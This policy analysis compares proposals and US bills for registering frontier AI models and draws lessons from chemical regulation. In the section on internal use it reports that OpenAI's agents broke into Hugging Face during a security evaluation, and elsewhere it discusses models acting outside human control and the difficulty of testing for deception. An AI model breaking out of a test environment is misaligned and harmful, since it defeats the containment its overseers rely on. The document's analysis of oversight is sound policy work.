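*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed registration because officials knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them about their models. A developer whose model was slightly more capable than GPT-4 would tell a secure government office the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the model and the data, and the office would keep the filing confidential. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration. It would be illegal for companies, public bodies or individuals to deploy or use an unregistered model.

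The ban on use would make customers check that a model is registered, as customs officers do for chemicals. They would need a public list of registered models, even if the filings stayed secret. This duty is better suited to a bank that buys access to a model than to a teenager using a chatbot.

Hadfield and colleagues also expect the register to expose bad actors, because most companies that mean no harm will register and the others will stand out. Experience with registering chemicals only weakly supports this. When inspectors found unregistered substances after 2018, they mostly responded with advice or an order to comply, which suggests that many of the companies had been careless or ignorant. Failure to register should be stronger evidence of bad intent for frontier models, because a training run of 10^26 operations has to be deliberate.

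McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, worked the idea out in detail in 2024. A developer would register a model before deploying it and would supply:

- the company's details, and whether it publishes the model's weights
- the number of parameters, the compute used at each stage of training, the hardware, and a broad description of the architecture
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
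- the security measures that protect the model
- what the model does, and how the company monitors it after release
- how the company evaluated the model, and the results

The government would run the register with little outsourcing. Twice a year, each developer would either correct its entries or confirm that they were still accurate. Third parties that use a frontier model would have to verify that it is registered. The government would fine offenders a percentage of their yearly turnover.

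The twice-yearly review fixes a weakness of REACH, whose registrations never expire and often go without updates. An official can see at once that a developer has missed a fixed date, but must investigate to prove that a company should have noticed a change.

To save work, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain full information only for the most capable model on each measurable dimension. This feature looks riskier, because a less capable model in the family may be more dangerous if its safeguards are weaker. China's register also lists families, so officials may have tested a different model from the one people now use.

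The proposal is also vulnerable to the problem that undermined TSCA, since a developer that had run no evaluations would have nothing to report. It would help to make a small change to the form so that it lists the main dangers and requires an entry for each, with a reason wherever the developer has run no test. REACH registrants must give such reasons, and although many are poor, ECHA can see where the gaps are.

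### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a start-up that met these thresholds even if it had few sales.

Each developer would file its safety framework with a federal regulator, which would publish all the frameworks in one catalogue. A framework would have to address five subjects: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and models that act outside human control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, what result would lead it to act, and when it would alert the authorities.

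The regulator would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Government examiners would then check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate, whereas Illinois's audits cover only whether the developer follows it.

ARI doesn't propose a licence, but release could still depend on the examiners. Every framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute, and during that time the effect on the developer would be close to that of a licence.

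The blueprint's most original filing covers how much of a developer's own research its AI systems do. ARI takes the timetable from American company reporting, with a report every quarter and another within four business days of any material change. Developers would give figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person reviewed. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight. They would give the federal government more information about how companies use AI to build new models, DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). A related bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track the same trend, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

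Chemical law has no equivalent, because chemicals don't help design new chemicals. But ARI seems to have noticed the incentive that made chemical companies avoid tests, and it promises that no developer will be penalized "for a truthful disclosure alone". This removes only part of the incentive, since a worrying figure could still lead to closer examination and stricter reporting.

### Three bills in Congress

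The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to a register. It grew out of a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. They introduced the bill itself in July. Under the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would register with a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce, who would keep a public registry. Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model by the time it deployed it. The bill sorts developers by what they earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

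| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

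A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $20 million in yearly sales can stay out of New York's register. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, it would have to register after three years, when its sales had reached $60 million, if it had spent half of its investors' money on AI. The sponsors say that tying the duties to development spending spares smaller innovators what a supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls "unnecessary federal red tape".

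Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bear on weaknesses in existing laws. A developer would have to report loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, even if nobody was harmed. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold in California's law, which generally requires at least an injury, but it would have been much more likely to require a report under the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only in-house, much as TSCA requires companies to report substantial risks.

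The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a model with a dangerous skill could require fewer operations than the threshold, and the regulator would have no power to include it.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that the very largest developers alone would need an outside verdict on whether their safety practices are adequate, while those in the large tier would need only a certificate that they had followed their own frameworks. Under the bill, practices are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A toxicologist can compare a dose with a safe dose, but the verifier would have to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of mass death, with no agreed measure for either.

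Trahan issued a revised outline in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It sets out a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

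The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the developer used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, defends it by saying that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest bill but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every 73 days would release seven in that time.

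| Proposal | What the developer files | When | Who checks | Whether release depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Size, methods, data, known capabilities | Before deployment | Government office | On being registered |
| McKernon and colleagues | Those, plus security, monitoring and evaluation results | Before deployment, then review twice a year | Government | On being registered |
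| ARI's blueprint | Safety framework; quarterly filings on automated research | In cycles, and within four business days of a material change | Government examiners, perhaps private verifiers later | Not normally; a dispute or an emergency order can halt it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Registration, framework, report on each model | Report by the date of deployment | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest | No, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |
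| MONITOR Act | Application for approval | Before release | Independent verifiers | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Safety framework and incident reports; models open to testing | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators | The Secretary of Commerce can block it |

### California's next steps

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer and colleagues defend California's law as a way to produce evidence while nobody knows what the right rules are. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad policies and that waiting could leave people exposed. California can learn from what developers disclose and legislate again later. The report doesn't propose a federal register or a licence.

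They want the state to improve the supply of people who can evaluate models, the flow of information about serious incidents, and its readiness for AI systems that take over AI research. They also consider some basic questions open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a safety framework should be.

TSCA was also supposed to produce evidence, but it mostly collected what companies already had. California's law is better placed to produce it because large developers must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. The amount of evidence will depend on how thoroughly developers look for risks, so the supply of outside evaluators matters a great deal. The ASSURE Act, a proposed state law, would help provide them. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's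 rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### A thin register or a full dossier

A thin register holds names, dates, compute and a contact person. It takes little work to fill in, and an official can tell whether an entry is complete without being an expert. It would do little to prevent an incident, but it would help investigators identify whose model was involved afterwards.

A full dossier could do more, but only if competent staff review it. ECHA has checked only a minority of dossiers, and about three in four of those did not meet the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise argues that the requirement for a pre-release assessment in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would bind only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models.

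An AI regulator would have fewer dossiers to check than ECHA. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each releases a model every 73 days, the regulator receives 25 dossiers a year. At ECHA's rate of five checks per employee a year, five people could check them all, or fifty if a model took ten times as much work as a chemical. The institute suggests that, with so few companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new market of private assessors.

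Congress would have to provide those fifty people. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for doing too little to set up the office. If the office had no staff, the thin register would be the better choice, because dossiers that nobody reads can give the public false confidence.

The bills that rely on private assessors face the problem of who pays the assessors. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer could choose and pay its own auditor as long as neither had a financial interest in the other. This would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but not one who wants to be rehired the next year. ARI's solution is more thorough. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. Government examiners would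 do all the work at first, and even in the final phase the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each subject.

Deciding what a full dossier should contain is harder. REACH can prescribe a 90-day rat study because laboratories agree on how to run one, but there is still no agreed way to test a model for deception. ARI's framework is a sensible compromise. The law sets the subjects a dossier must cover, the developer chooses the tests and has to defend them, and the regulator raises the minimum as methods improve. Results from different companies would still be hard to compare in the early years, but a developer could no longer leave out a subject because it had never investigated it.

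### Training, internal use or release

Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 January, begins using it for its own work on 1 May and releases it on 1 August. Under the design by McKernon and colleagues, the government might first hear of the model at the end of July. SAFE AI would bring in evaluators before 1 May. The EU already expects the developer to give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold, which could well be before training starts.

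The two early designs require registration at deployment, which is roughly how REACH treats a new substance in a research laboratory. After notifying ECHA, a company can experiment with the substance for five years without registering it, on the reasonable assumption that it will stay in the laboratory. AI agents, however, have left the environments their developers put them in. In its blueprint, ARI notes evidence that models can become dangerously capable while only their developers have access to them. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", in a letter published by ARI (2026).

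Even a check before internal use may come too late, because a model can cause harm while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need to know before testing began how the company planned to contain the model.

The difficulty with early registration is that the developer doesn't yet know what it has made. Nobody can report the hacking ability of a model that doesn't exist, any more than a chemist can test a molecule before making it. A register could get round this by collecting information in stages:

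1. Before training, the developer gives the planned compute, the data, the security around the weights, and its plan for containing the model during tests.
2. Before internal use, it adds the results of its first evaluations.
3. Before release, it adds the remaining results and the safeguards for the public.

Under REACH, companies can submit a plan instead of results for the most expensive studies, so regulators have some experience with files that companies complete later. They have also found that companies are in no hurry to finish once they have a registration number. Each stage of registering a model would therefore need a deadline, and the next stage could not begin until the required work was done.

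"Internal use" would also need a definition. An engineer who types a question into a half-trained model has used it, and requiring a filing each time would overwhelm the regulator. The duty to file could instead begin when the model first gets access to systems it could damage, such as the company's own code or the open internet. Even then, early filings would reveal a company's plans, and some would describe training runs that the company later abandoned, so the register would have to keep the first stage confidential.

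### One register or several

AEI groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, areas where they have a lot in common. They differ more on registration, which only New York and Illinois require, and on outside audits, which only Illinois requires. A developer can probably fill in two short registration forms without much trouble, but the burden would grow if each state began to require its own evaluations.

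One REACH registration for a chemical covers the whole EU, but Britain set up its own register when it left. The OECD's system for the mutual acceptance of data is a compromise in which countries keep their own laws but accept each other's studies. AI regulators could also accept each other's studies once they had agreed on methods.

Congress has mainly debated a blunter solution, stopping the states from legislating. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it do more harm than good. FRONTIER's July text would still have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington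 block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that would also have overridden state laws. That had changed by December, and none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

ARI proposes one-way recognition, in which a developer that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state's duty on the same conduct, as long as the federal duty was at least as protective. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, so meeting a federal deadline of 48 hours would satisfy it, but meeting one of 15 days would not. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether a federal examination is "at least as protective" as an Illinois audit, and a developer that guessed wrong could end up in court.

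There is a good argument for several registers while the rules are so new, because a second regulator may notice what the first missed, as Illinois officials did with EPA's confidential files. Singer and colleagues also expect California's experience to inform federal policy. A single federal register would be tidier, but if its office were as slow with old products as EPA was, no other regulator would be doing the job.

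### Whether a register turns into a licence

Developers have reason to worry that a government with a list of models will eventually want a veto over them. The register proposed by Hadfield and colleagues would not necessarily bring other requirements, but they call registration "an important foundational step" wherever the public later wants licensing. McKernon and colleagues excluded licensing from their design, though a later legislature could remove that exclusion.

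Chemical regulation shows that a register can turn into a licensing system but does not have to. TSCA started in 1976 as a notification law that let companies proceed if the regulator did not object, and 40 years later Congress turned it into something close to a licence for new chemicals. REACH has kept registration separate from authorisation for nearly two decades, and an attempt to let ECHA revoke bad registrations failed. China's filing system became a licence in practice, because officials can delay an application for as long as they like.

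In the United States, calls for licensing came before any register existed. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, before opinion moved towards published safety frameworks. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI safety review office in the Department of Commerce. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of powerful models before they could go on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Bullock traces the shift in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Politicians seem to have responded far more to alarm about what models can do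 than to the existence of a registration form.

The federal government may already be deciding which models developers can release. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which fits ARI's claim that officials regularly prevent releases. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If this account is right, a statute could limit officials' power as well as add to it. FRONTIER's July text would make its emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court.

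People who fear the models more than the officials may think such limits go too far. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

The risk of a register becoming a licence depends a good deal on what the office may do with a bad filing. Under the 2023 design, it could strike off a model for "inadequate" disclosure, and nobody could then lawfully use that model. The official who judges whether a filing is adequate would therefore control which models people may use. REACH avoids this by limiting ECHA to a completeness check, but companies then keep their registration numbers however bad their data are. It's hard to see how a register could avoid both problems, though a right of appeal and a published list of what makes a filing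 adequate would reduce the first.

### Speech, relocation and paperwork

China's filing system shows that a government can use a register to control what models output. The regulator won't accept a filing until the provider shows that its model refuses forbidden questions. American proposals are narrower. FRONTIER's July text uses much the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the Illinois law and excludes information that people can readily find elsewhere, so an official would struggle to base a rule about political opinions on it.

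ARI's blueprint poses a greater risk to free speech. One of its five subjects is harmful manipulation, including large influence operations, and the regulator would set binding standards for it. A future administration might describe its opponents' messages as an influence operation. Regulators could add subjects but not remove them, so only Congress could take this one out. The blueprint offers some protection, since the standards would have to be based on what models can do, and courts could review an emergency order. But a register would be safest for free speech if it left persuasion to other laws.

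A second worry is that developers will move abroad. European chemical law deals with this by requiring importers to register substances just as European manufacturers do. The 2023 proposal for AI would have the same effect, because American customers couldn't use an unregistered model, wherever its developer was based. Some American chemical companies now prefer to launch new products in Europe, even though they must supply more data there, which suggests that delay drives companies away more than filing does. Rules about training and internal use are easier to escape, because a company could train a model and use it internally in another country, then register only when it wanted to sell.

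The chemical record gives the most support to the objection that paperwork can replace safety. European companies spent more on writing dossiers and negotiating with each other than on tests. Industry critics of the June draft complained about its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The coalition of safety campaigners that wrote to the Senate in September argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards, because companies that write their own rules can follow them perfectly and still be unsafe.

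Singer and colleagues would reply that nobody can write good standards without the evidence that disclosure produces. That argument is persuasive where experts still disagree, such as on how to test a model for deception. It is weaker for measures developers already know how to take, such as sealing a test environment so that a model can't reach another company's computers. A regulator could require those measures now and use the filings to gather evidence on the harder subjects.
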